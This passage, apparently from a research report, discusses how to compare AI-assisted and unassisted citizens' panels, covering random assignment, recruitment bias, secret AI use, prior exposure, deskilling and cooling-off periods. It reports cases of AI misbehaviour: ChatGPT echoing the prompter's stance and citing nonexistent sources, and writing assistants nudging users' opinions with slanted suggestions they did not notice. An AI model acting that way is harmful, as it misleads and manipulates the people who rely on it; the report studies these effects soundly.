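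| People who never had AI | What has AI done to people's judgment altogether? | Only roughly, from old records and unusual people |
| People reasoning under ideal conditions | What should people conclude? | No |

In the earlier example, 70 percent of the assisted panel and 50 percent of the unassisted panel favoured settlement. If only 40 percent would have favoured it had AI never existed, then the adviser accounts for 20 points and years of living with AI account for another 10. Comparing the two panels can reveal only the adviser's 20.

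Recovering the other 10 is not easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, notes that researchers sometimes restrict a control group to the online resources of 2023. This partly recreates an older internet, but the people using it have still lived through the years since. Deliberative polls from before chatbots recorded the views of people who had never used one, but nobody asked them about digital settlers. Organisers could recruit people who avoid AI today, but such people probably also differ from their neighbours in age, work or religion.

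A poor performance by the unassisted panel also does not show that AI has damaged its members' judgment. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that people who do worse after losing AI may have changed, or may simply lack a useful tool. A driver who gets lost without satellite navigation may have lost her sense of direction, or she may just need a map. Other studies are needed to show how exposure to AI affects people.

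An unassisted panel's verdict should not be treated as what people would conclude under ideal conditions, because excluding AI does not remove a panel's ordinary failings. Carlsmith suggests treating imagined ideal versions of oneself as possible advisers and deciding how far to trust each of them. It is sensible to treat an unassisted panel the same way. An assembly that prefers the panel's verdict to the AI-assisted one should be able to give a reason, such as evidence that the AI adviser left out an important objection.

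## Setting up assisted and unassisted panels side by side

In April 2026, two groups of residents met a week apart at a community centre in Ravensthorpe, in the north of England, to propose local climate projects. Only one group had an AI assistant. Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* that the groups otherwise followed the same three-hour programme, with a human facilitator at each table. In the assisted group, the facilitators typed people's questions into the assistant and read its answers aloud.

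Two council climate officers and a university researcher then scored all 42 proposals without knowing which group had written each one. All three gave the assisted group higher marks. One officer's average was 6.7 out of 10 for the assisted group and 5.1 for the unassisted group, and the average improvement across the three scorers was about 37 percent. The assisted group wrote 18 proposals and the unassisted group wrote 24, because consulting the assistant took time.

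This is encouraging for AI advice, but the assistant isn't the only possible explanation. The community centre recruited the participants, and Spaiser and colleagues do not report assigning them to groups at random. All three men were in the unassisted group, for example. With only one group of each kind, a few able members could account for much of the gap. The assistant also drew on a library of scientific and council documents, so part of its effect may come from access to those documents.

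### The protocol

An assembly on digital settlers could avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps in order:

1. Organisers write down the question, the ballot, the timetable and the rules on AI before they know who will take part.
2. They draw one pool of members by lot. Everyone in it agrees to serve either with or without an AI adviser.
3. Each member privately records an initial view on the 0 to 10 scale and gives reasons for it.
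4. A random draw assigns members to the arms, which are the conditions that an experiment compares. One arm has the AI adviser and the other does not.
5. Every panel receives the same question, briefing, witnesses and hours.
6. The panels meet separately, and members promise not to discuss the question with anyone on another panel.
7. Each member votes by secret ballot and writes down the reasons that mattered most, before learning how any other panel voted.
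8. Organisers compare the votes and reasons.

Members should record their initial views before they are assigned to a panel, because knowing their assignment might change their answers. Organisers can also use these views to make the panels more alike, by pairing members with similar views and ages and tossing a coin to decide which of the two joins the assisted panel. Facilitators should draw lots too, or the best ones may all end up on one side. The assisted and unassisted sides each need more than one panel, since members of a panel influence each other.

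To give every panel the same evidence, organisers need to put the adviser's library in the unassisted panel's room, on paper or in a plain searchable archive. Matching the panels' hours is harder, because the assisted panel will spend some of its time consulting the adviser. Keeping the hours equal and counting the lost discussion as part of the adviser's effect is simpler than giving that panel extra time, which would also give it longer to think. Any assembly that used the adviser would lose the same discussion time.

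In Ravensthorpe, the organisers made sure no close relatives were in different groups. The unassisted group met first, and the organisers asked its members not to talk about the event for a week. This order kept the assistant's ideas away from the unassisted group, but news that broke during the week could have influenced only the assisted group. Holding both panels on the same weekend in different buildings avoids this problem but requires two sets of staff.

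The written reasons can help investigators explain a gap in the votes. If many assisted members mention that nobody could recall the settlers, and no unassisted member does, investigators can examine whether that point explains the gap. Whoever reads the reasons should not know which panel they came from. This can be difficult, because members who have spent three weekends with a chatbot may pick up its writing style.

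A Finnish experiment follows much of this protocol. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a randomised trial in spring 2026 with about 400 university students. Its four arms give students AI help with learning about the topic, with combining their viewpoints, with both, or with neither. Researchers can therefore tell at which stage AI makes a difference, which they couldn't do by comparing one assisted arm with one unassisted arm.

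The students' topic was the use of AI in higher education, so students in the AI arms were also directly experiencing what they were judging. A clumsy AI summary might turn a student against AI in teaching even if it contained no argument against it. The question about digital settlers raises a similar problem, since members who grow fond of their AI adviser may feel warmer toward digital minds in general.

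### Recruiting members before they learn their arm

Few people accept an invitation to an assembly, even when it doesn't mention AI. For a Finnish assembly on household energy use in early 2025, researchers sent 8,000 letters and got 186 volunteers, of whom 58 confirmed a place. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025) note in their report on the assembly, *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena*, that men and graduates were over-represented, even though the organisers held an extra round of recruitment for women only. Two panels of 58 would have needed nearly two thirds of the volunteers.

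Mentioning AI probably makes recruitment harder. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults chosen to resemble the German population. Each read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from twelve that included choosing participants, checking facts and summarising arguments. The survey attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans, again at random. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part.

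When humans did the task, 47.4 percent of answers were on the willing side of the scale, compared with 40.0 percent when AI did it. The share of answers that predicted good deliberation was also lower with AI, at 47.5 percent compared with 56.9 percent. Among people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason. People who saw large risks in AI were especially put off by its use, while general attitudes to technology made no detectable difference.

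The respondents only read descriptions, and people may feel differently after trying AI-assisted deliberation. Members of the Finnish energy assembly, which used ChatGPT, reported less fear of AI at the end than at the start. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch were interested in people who would never take part, and their absence can distort a comparison between assisted and unassisted panels.

Suppose organisers recruit the two panels separately and tell people which one they would join. Of every 100 people invited, 47 would join the unassisted panel, and 23 of those favour digital settlement. Seven of the 47 would refuse to join a panel with an AI adviser. People who fear AI are probably also wary of digital settlers, so suppose six of the seven oppose settlement. That leaves 40 people who would join the assisted panel, 22 of them in favour. Before deliberation begins, support is therefore 49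 percent on the unassisted panel and 55 percent on the assisted one.

Organisers can prevent this by sending everyone the same invitation. It should say that some panels will have an AI adviser, that a draw will decide which, and that volunteers must accept either result. People who refuse to work with AI will then be missing from both kinds of panel. The comparison will be fair, but it will apply only to people who are prepared to use an AI adviser. If organisers also want to hear from those who refuse, they can convene an extra panel for them and keep its votes out of the comparison.

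Some members may still leave when they learn which panel they are in. Organisers should ask them to vote anyway, and count their votes with the panel they were randomly assigned to. Otherwise the assisted panel's results will leave out people who quit because they dislike AI.

### Where AI can enter

Blank extends a classification by the researcher Sammy McKinney and sorts the uses of AI in an assembly into six phases: planning, random selection, learning, deliberation, facilitation and decision-making, and follow-up. People have proposed uses in nearly all of them. AI could group the public's suggestions for an agenda, simplify briefings, suggest questions for experts or answer members' questions itself. It could facilitate the discussion, rate its quality or play devil's advocate. Afterwards, it could merge the results from many small groups, draft a statement that most members might accept,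 and explain the outcome to the public. It could also translate throughout.

DemocracyNext suggests sorting these uses by how much the people deliberating lose. Automating chores such as transcription and scheduling loses them almost nothing, because they learned nothing from doing them. Other uses involve a real loss but may still be worthwhile, for example when AI writes a first summary that members then question and revise. Handing over tasks such as facilitation or making sense of what people said destroys what makes the exercise deliberation.

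These classes are a good starting point for deciding what an unassisted panel may use, but they only concern members' skills. To set a baseline, organisers also need to ask whether a tool could change what members hear or conclude about the issue. For instance, DemocracyNext counts translation as doing little harm to members' skills, yet a slanted translation could change votes. The table applies both tests to the main places where AI can enter. Some classifications are judgment calls, since a tool's effects depend on how people use it.

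| Where AI can enter | Cost to deliberation | Rule for the unassisted panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Nearly free | Allow lottery and scheduling software, used on the whole pool before the draw |
| Briefings | Perhaps worth it | People write and check one pack for all panels |
| Expert witnesses | Perhaps worth it, if AI only filters questions | Members choose their own questions, and witnesses disclose any use of AI |
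| Transcription | Nearly free | Allow it for the researchers' records, with automatic summaries switched off |
| Translation | Nearly free | Allow it if every panel uses the same tool |
| Facilitation | Destructive | Human facilitators, with no AI prompts |
| Summaries | Perhaps worth it if members revise them, otherwise destructive | Members or human note-takers write them |
| Drafting | Perhaps worth it if members revise the draft, otherwise destructive | Members write their own text |

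The ban on AI prompts for facilitators matters because a facilitator can pass on an adviser's influence without anyone noticing. Suppose a chatbot privately suggests that the facilitator ask the group about the benefits of settlement. Members will hear the question as coming from a human and spend twenty minutes on it. Even a tool that never mentions the issue can affect the result. DemocracyNext describes a Stanford platform that gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and stops them when it runs out, which could cut off someone who needs longer to tell a personal story.

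AI models, at least older ones, have been weak at writing briefings. In the University of Bath trial, ChatGPT tended to agree with the stance of whoever prompted it and often cited papers, articles or websites that did not exist. In Finland, the organisers asked ChatGPT to summarise a national climate plan in 700 to 1,000 words. Its first attempt was about 300 words long and covered the themes rather haphazardly. After several attempts, the researchers chose a better version and added the missing details themselves. Current models would probably do much better, but a briefing can be well written and still leave out the best objection.

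### What happened when AI wrote the questions

The Finnish assembly provides the most detailed evidence about a small and apparently harmless use of AI, choosing questions for expert witnesses. At the first meeting, ChatGPT turned the questions from all the small groups into a list of nine. At the second, the groups wrote their own questions because the organisers wanted a point of comparison. In one session at the third meeting, ChatGPT reduced each group's list to two questions, and members could decide only which to ask first.

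After each meeting, members rated the questions from 0 (useless) to 10 (useful). The averages were 7.9 with AI, 5.6 without it and 4.4 with it again. Ratings fell when AI was removed and fell further when it returned, so the averages don't show whether AI improved the questions. The topics had changed between meetings, the novelty may have worn off, and at the third meeting members couldn't edit what the AI gave them. Jäske and colleagues accept that their data can't show which of these explains the fall. Having some groups use AI and others not, at the same meeting and on the same topic, would have ruled out most of these explanations.

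The questions themselves are more revealing than the ratings. Facilitators reported that ChatGPT gave almost every group the same questions at the third meeting, so the experts' answers were rather one-sided. The organisers noticed that ChatGPT's first list left out critical questions, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. Questions beginning with "why" also tended to disappear. After the meeting without AI, by contrast, the experts told the organisers that members had put them in a difficult position.

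McKinney had suggested that AI could help members challenge experts, but here it seems to have shielded the experts from challenge. ChatGPT made the members' questions more polite and more general, which changed what members learned from the witnesses, although nobody had intended it to favour a side on energy policy. The organisers had used GPT-4o and asked it to find recurring themes, so a newer model with a different prompt might have kept the awkward questions.

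AI was more successful at sorting text. It condensed 27 factual claims into a list of no more than ten. Members then edited the list, which took longer than the organisers had planned, and voted eight claims into their final statement. AI also grouped more than 120 draft recommendations under headings, and members adopted 22. Facilitators liked the grouping but warned that it might lose interesting details. One facilitator wondered whether members would write less carefully if they saw their writing as text for an AI to process, although no member said so.

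A chatbot built in Wuppertal, Germany, is a useful model for the assisted panel because it does not bring in a large library of its own. Members of a local assembly on democratic participation could ask it at any time about what the experts had told them. The University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025) explains that some people do not dare to ask questions in front of an audience, and that the chatbot was meant to answer their questions in simple language. Blank evaluated the test through observation, repeated surveys and interviews. These methods can show how members used the chatbot and what they thought of it, but not what the same assembly would have recommended without it.

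### Juries and conclaves

Rules about software will not help if members ask a chatbot about the question in the evening. Courts and the Catholic Church have long experience of isolating a group while it makes a decision.

Judges occasionally sequester a jury, which means housing the jurors together and controlling what they read and whom they talk to. In the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson, the jurors lived in a hotel for 265 days. Guards monitored their calls and removed coverage of the case from their newspapers. This shielded the jurors from most of the enormous publicity, but it also caused serious problems. The judge dismissed ten jurors during the trial, and others protested about their treatment. The remaining jurors reached a verdict in less than four hours, perhaps because the evidence had already convinced them or because they badly wanted to go home.

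The cardinals who elect a pope work under stricter rules. They give up their phones, see no newspapers or television, and swear an oath of secrecy, as do the cooks and drivers who serve them. Technicians sweep the rooms for hidden devices. In 2025, 133 cardinals chose Leo XIV on the second day of the conclave.

The Church originally locked cardinals in partly to hurry them up. After a thirteenth-century election at Viterbo took almost three years, Pope Gregory X ruled that cardinals should live in seclusion and get less food if they took too long. An assembly on digital settlers should avoid this pressure, because isolation is unpleasant and people who want it to end have a reason to agree too soon.

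A milder version is probably enough. The Finnish organisers housed members in a Helsinki hotel for two weekends, and an unassisted panel could be housed the same way, with phones in lockers and a staffed telephone for family emergencies. On the weekdays in between, organisers would have to rely on members' promises. A single residential week would avoid this problem, but many carers and shift workers could not come, and unlike jurors, they are free to refuse. Whatever the organisers choose, the assisted panel should follow the same rules, except for having its adviser, so that being without phones does not account for part of the difference between the panels.

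Isolating an unassisted panel does not remove the outside influences its members bring with them. Before a papal conclave begins, the cardinals spend days discussing the Church's needs while they can still read the news. In 1903, a cardinal from Kraków announced inside the conclave that the Austrian emperor vetoed one of the leading candidates, a message the emperor had given him beforehand. A panel member who has discussed digital minds with a chatbot for years can also bring its arguments into the room, and may sincerely think of them as her own. Courts sometimes deal with a similar problem by moving a trial, as they did when the Oklahoma City bombing case went to Denver, but organisers would struggle to find a city where nobody has used AI.

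## Prior exposure to AI and loss of practice

AI can influence an unassisted panel even when phones are locked away. Any such influence is contamination. A member might secretly ask a chatbot about digital settlers in the evening, or she might have absorbed views and phrases from AI long before the assembly met. She might also have relied on AI for so many years that she now reasons less well without it. Secret use and absorbed views usually make the assisted and unassisted panels look more alike, whereas lost skill can make them differ more, so no single correction will deal with all contamination.

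### Secret use during the deliberation

Nobody seems to have measured how often members of a citizens' panel break a ban on AI. The closest evidence comes from paid online survey respondents, and the figures vary widely. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model to summarise a text. That estimate is now old, and summarising is an especially easy task to hand to AI.

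In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a more typical survey, about drones and privacy, in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 84 percent of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent of those who took the same survey on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers. None of the 150 Prolific participants in the whole study admitted using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, they flagged none, compared with four without the promise, a difference that could easily be chance.

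Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a more direct method, matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 surveys and tasks they had submitted on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. Participants had used ChatGPT for only 1 percent of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the three years. But 68 percent of them had used it at least once, and just 21 people produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions. In over half of the assisted submissions, participants used AI to help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference, which is the kind of answer panels are meant to provide.

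The 1 percent figure could be too low, because most people in the sample also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. It could also be too high for the general public, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week. Survey workers risk little by using AI. They were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly banned it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* suggests that researchers don't look very hard for AI use. Of the 44 researchers in that 2026 survey who had noticed AI-written answers in their own studies, only five used automated detectors.

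A panel that meets in person is easier to supervise than a survey, but each breach can do more damage. A survey respondent who cheats usually spoils only their own answers. In a panel of 50 seated at five tables of ten, two members at different tables might consult a chatbot overnight and repeat its best arguments the next morning. Only 4 percent of the panel would have cheated, but 40 percent would have heard some of the chatbot's arguments.

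A strict ban also drives some people away. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The 57 developers in its experiment submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, and another finished none of his AI-free tasks.

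METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. But it thinks the experiment understated the benefit of AI, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. An assembly that requires volunteers to accept a place on either panel could lose its keenest AI users in the same way, along with people who refuse to work with AI.

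### Views and words absorbed beforehand

Members can obey every rule and still bring AI's influence with them, for example in their vocabulary. ChatGPT uses certain words, such as "delve", unusually often. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, looked for these words in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. They compared "delve" with other words whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the use of "delve" rose relative to those words in both sets of recordings. In the talks, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 1 percent. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common.

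Some lecturers may have read out notes that ChatGPT wrote, so the podcasts are better evidence that people have changed how they talk. Using a word like "delve" doesn't mean that a member has acquired an opinion about digital minds. The finding matters mainly because people pick up words from each other, so someone who has never used a chatbot can still pick up some of its vocabulary.

Experiments show that writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Independent judges rated their posts as leaning towards that side, and their own answers in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in two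 experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested slanted completions for their sentences. Most did not notice the slant, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

Members are therefore unlikely to discount AI's influence just because an organiser has told them to. But these experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so they don't show how much of the shift lasts a month, let alone the years that may pass between a member's conversations with a chatbot and her first day on a panel.

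### The arithmetic of dilution

Absorbed views shrink the measured difference between the panels. Suppose that people who had never met any of the adviser's influence would give digital settlement an average of 5.0 on the ten-point scale, and that the adviser would raise this to 6.0. Its full effect is 1.0. Now suppose that 40 percent of this effect has already reached everyone in the population, through earlier chats, newspapers and friends. The unassisted panel finishes at 5.4. The assisted panel still finishes at 6.0, provided that meeting the arguments twice adds nothing, and the gap is 0.6. In general:

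observed difference = (1 − share already absorbed) × full effect

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, provide a more exact way to put this. They define two effects at a given time:

- The global effect, τ, is the result for people who have always had assistance minus the result for people who have never had it.
- The skilling effect, λ, is the result for people who have just lost assistance minus the result for people who have never had it.

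An unassisted panel of former AI users counts as a panel of people who have just lost assistance. Under the definitions, the gap between it and an always-assisted panel is τ − λ, or 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the example. Such effects are easy to overlook. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm.

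Secret AI use can shrink a measured effect in the same way. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10 percent of survey responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the formula predicts. They also cite one in which AI help made an estimate too large, so the formula usually holds, but not always. It applies when AI moves the unassisted panel towards the position the adviser would have recommended. If members have spent years using a chatbot that opposed digital settlement, and the assembly's adviser supports it, earlier exposure could widen the gap between the assisted and unassisted panels.

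An investigator who knew that the share was 40 percent could correct for the dilution by dividing the measured gap of 0.6 by the remaining share, also 0.6, to recover the full effect of 1.0. In practice she would have to guess the share, and if it could be anywhere between 20 and 60 percent, a measured gap of 0.6 is compatible with a full effect from 0.75 to 1.5. Dilution also makes the gap harder to distinguish from chance. Other things being equal, detecting a difference of 0.6 takes nearly three times as many people as detecting a difference of 1.0.

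Agreement between the panels is therefore weaker evidence that the adviser has little effect as prior exposure spreads. Suppose the panels are large enough to detect any gap above 0.5 points, and investigators find none. If members had no earlier exposure, the adviser's full effect is probably below 0.5 points. If they had already absorbed 40 percent of that effect, it could be as large as 0.83 points. If they had absorbed 90 percent, it could be 5 points, which is half the scale.

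The 0.6 still correctly measures what the adviser adds for people as they are now, but a small gap does not prove that AI has had little influence on what people think.

### Skills weakened by reliance on AI

A member could hold no opinions that came from AI and still have lost a skill by using it, such as following a long argument. Whether this happens depends partly on the tool. The complexity scientist David Krakauer distinguishes complementary tools, which leave a skill behind, from competitive ones, which replace it. DemocracyNext applies this distinction to deliberation and treats it as something to test by taking the tool away and seeing whether the ability remains. An abacus is complementary because people who have trained with one can still do arithmetic without it. A tool is competitive if the ability gets worse once the tool is gone. A tool can also compete with one skill while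 making room for another. A calculator, for example, may weaken mental arithmetic but free people to do harder mathematics.

The best-known test of this kind with AI took place in Polish hospitals and clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, their centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

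The study had no control group, so the decline may not mean that the doctors had stopped looking as carefully. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas become more common with age. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, though other differences between the two periods may remain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists further published criticisms, including that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. If the doctors had lost skill, these measures would probably have fallen too.

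A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. The change from before to after was not statistically significant in either group, but some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

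Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI system by the final measurements, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This difference may explain the conflict, and it suggests that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. But most members of an unassisted panel would resemble the Polish doctors, because they would use AI on weekdays and go without it at the weekend.

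Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing different periods, but so far they cover short exposures and simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), participants worked through a set of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. Then the AI vanished without warning and everyone faced three more problems alone. The people who had just lost it solved fewer of them in all three experiments:

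| Experiment | Had used AI | Had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve basic fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this screening by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers improved the design by testing everyone before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 6 points. Part of the remaining difference may reflect effort rather than ability, since participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, and those who had lost the AI tended to skip more problems. Participants who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the way they used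 it may not have caused the difference.

These results came after 10 to 15 minutes with AI, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. Longer use could make it worse, or people could recover as soon as they got used to working alone. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies broadly found that people did better while they had AI, but no better, or sometimes worse, once they no longer had it.

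Deciding what humanity owes to digital minds is quite different from solving fractions, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people can lose moral skill as well. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains her argument that acting well requires attending to the details of a situation and working to interpret them, and that people get better at this only through repeated practice. On this view, if an adviser does the interpreting, people practise less and gradually become less competent, even if the advice is good and they keep doing the right thing. For Vallor this would be a loss in itself, because moral skill is part of a good character and not just a means of getting correct answers.

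The argument is plausible but has had little testing. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the literature on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every adviser. Landes and colleagues compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window so she can see for herself. They think an adviser that only issues verdicts could weaken moral skill, but one that asks questions and lets users draw their own conclusions could strengthen it. They note that professional Go players improved after watching how AI played.

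The more skill people lose by depending on AI, the better its advice will look in a comparison between panels, even if the advice never improves. Suppose experts rate the quality of each panel's reasoning out of ten. People who had never used AI would score 6, the assisted panel scores 7, and the unassisted panel, out of practice, scores 5. The adviser appears to improve reasoning by 2 points, but only 1 point is improvement over what people could once do alone. The other point makes up for skill they lost by using AI. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, τ is 1 and λ is now −1, so τ − λ is 2.

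### Recording and reducing exposure

Organisers can start by asking each member, before the draw, how often they use AI and whether they have ever discussed digital minds with it. If the gap between the panels is 0.9 points among people who rarely use AI and 0.5 among people who use it daily, dilution is a reasonable explanation. However, members weren't randomly assigned their AI habits, so daily users may be harder to persuade for some other reason.

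Members' answers will also be incomplete. In the survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11 percent of workers said they had used AI on a Prolific study. A technique that hides individual answers raised this to 14 percent, which was not a significant difference. In chat histories from a separate group of regular users, the figure was 68 percent. Histories are better evidence than memory, but they contain private matters such as medical worries and family quarrels, so many members would reasonably refuse to share them. They also don't show when a member heard an argument from a relative who got it from a chatbot.

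Recruiting light users would reduce direct exposure, but the result would apply only to an already unusual group. Sehgal and colleagues found that about 63 percent of the workers they surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. Light users may also respond differently to an AI adviser because it is new to them. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of a person's first assistance from the habituation that follows, as she learns when to trust it or stops checking it. A study of assisted beginners mostly measures the immediate effect, but members of a future assembly will probably have had AI advisers since childhood.

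To counter the loss of skill, a town could hold discussions without AI every few months and draw its panels from the people who attend. The Norwegian results make it reasonable to hope that some abilities survive a period of AI use, but no one has shown how much practice would preserve or restore the ability to deliberate about a moral question. A town could test this by inviting a random half of its volunteers to the discussions and later comparing how well both halves reason without AI. Practice will not remove views that members have already absorbed from AI, and it may spread them, because people would bring chatbots' arguments to the discussions. If only regular attenders serve on panels, the panels will also stop resembling the town.

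Only deliberations held before people had chatbots are certain to be free of their influence. Archives of older assemblies and polls contain votes and briefings, and sometimes recordings of what members said. *DeliberationBench* uses old polls as a standard. Organisers could also give a new unassisted panel an old question with its original briefing, and see whether it reaches a different conclusion or gives a narrower range of reasons than the original panel did.

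In any comparison across years, AI would be only one possible cause of a change. A shift in opinion towards what AI advisers recommend would not be enough to show their influence, because advisers learn from recent human writing and could have moved together with the public for reasons unrelated to AI advice. For a question that the archives do not cover, such as one about digital settlers, organisers could start an archive by putting it to unassisted panels now and keeping full recordings. The panel members would already have had some exposure to AI, but probably less than anyone recruited in twenty years.

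## Cooling-off periods without AI

An assembly that can't spare members for a separate unassisted panel can get a baseline by asking the same people several times. Each member judges the question before hearing from the AI adviser and again straight afterwards. After a cooling-off period, a fixed interval without AI, members judge it a third time, and then the assembly holds its binding vote.

Suppose average support for digital settlement, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50 before the advice, 60 just after it and 57 four weeks later. The immediate shift is 10 points, and 7 remain when the assembly decides. Differences in schooling or religion between two panels can't distort this result, because the same people gave all three answers.

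However, the first judgment is a weaker baseline than an unassisted panel's verdict. If members give it on arrival, the 7 points also include the effect of ordinary deliberation. Organisers can avoid this by bringing in the adviser only after that deliberation, but then the adviser can't help members while they are still working out what to ask.

### What time removes and what it leaves

A member may be excited, want to please a friendly adviser, feel pressure from her table, or give too much weight to the argument she heard last. These influences should weaken once she goes home. New information stays with her unless she forgets it, and a new way of framing the question can stay too. If the adviser taught her to think of the settlers as humanity's children, she may still do so a month later. If it told her, wrongly, that the settlers could be recalled, a month at home will not by itself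 correct the mistake.

Economists have tested the effect of delay on anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers, although this costs them money.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play an ultimatum game over 10 euros. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer, and the other half first spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire. Without the delay, none accepted an offer of 1 euro and 16 percent accepted 2 euros. With the delay, 66 percent accepted 1 euro and 75 percent accepted 2 euros. Each version had only 42 responders, and many of them received fairer offers, so these percentages come from few people.

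Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a larger experiment online with a 24-hour pause. Responders decided whether to accept an offer of 2 out of 10, then learned that they could reconsider the next day. When they played for tickets in a lottery with 500-euro prizes, rejections fell from 27.7 to 20.5 percent. When they played for small amounts of cash, rejections fell only from 42.6 to 39.4 percent, which could easily be chance. One player who changed his mind said he had first wanted to retaliate against the proposer.

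Oddly, a delay of ten minutes had a much larger effect than one of a whole day. Among other differences between the experiments, the students in Maastricht had not yet answered when the delay began, whereas the online players had already committed themselves. This matters for an assembly because, as Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge, people may be reluctant to reverse a decision. Asking members for a judgment straight after the advice could therefore make the effect of the advice seem more lasting than it is. Organisers could test for this by asking only a random half of the members at that point and checking whether the other half end up closer to their original views.

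Neither experiment shows that people decide better after a pause. Someone who rejects an unfair offer may be standing up for fairness, and the delay made people more willing to tolerate unfairness. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when nobody can react until Monday. If an adviser truthfully described how settlers might mistreat other digital minds, members' horror could fade over a month even though the reasons for it had not changed.

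Consumer law also relies on pauses. In the European Union, people who buy something online or from a doorstep seller usually have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The share who withdraw is poor evidence of whether the pause improves decisions, because a person who returns a coat may have reconsidered or found that it doesn't fit. The purchase also stands unless the buyer acts. An assembly should instead require everyone to vote again, so that forgetting to object does not count as agreement. In the experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, an email with a link brought 93 percent of those who had received the unfair offer back to the decision page.

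### How long changes caused by AI last

A pause can weaken an influence only if the influence fades during the pause, and a well-known study of AI persuasion found no significant fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average. In the first of two experiments, the researchers asked people again after 10 days and after two months, and belief had not changed significantly since the end of the chat.

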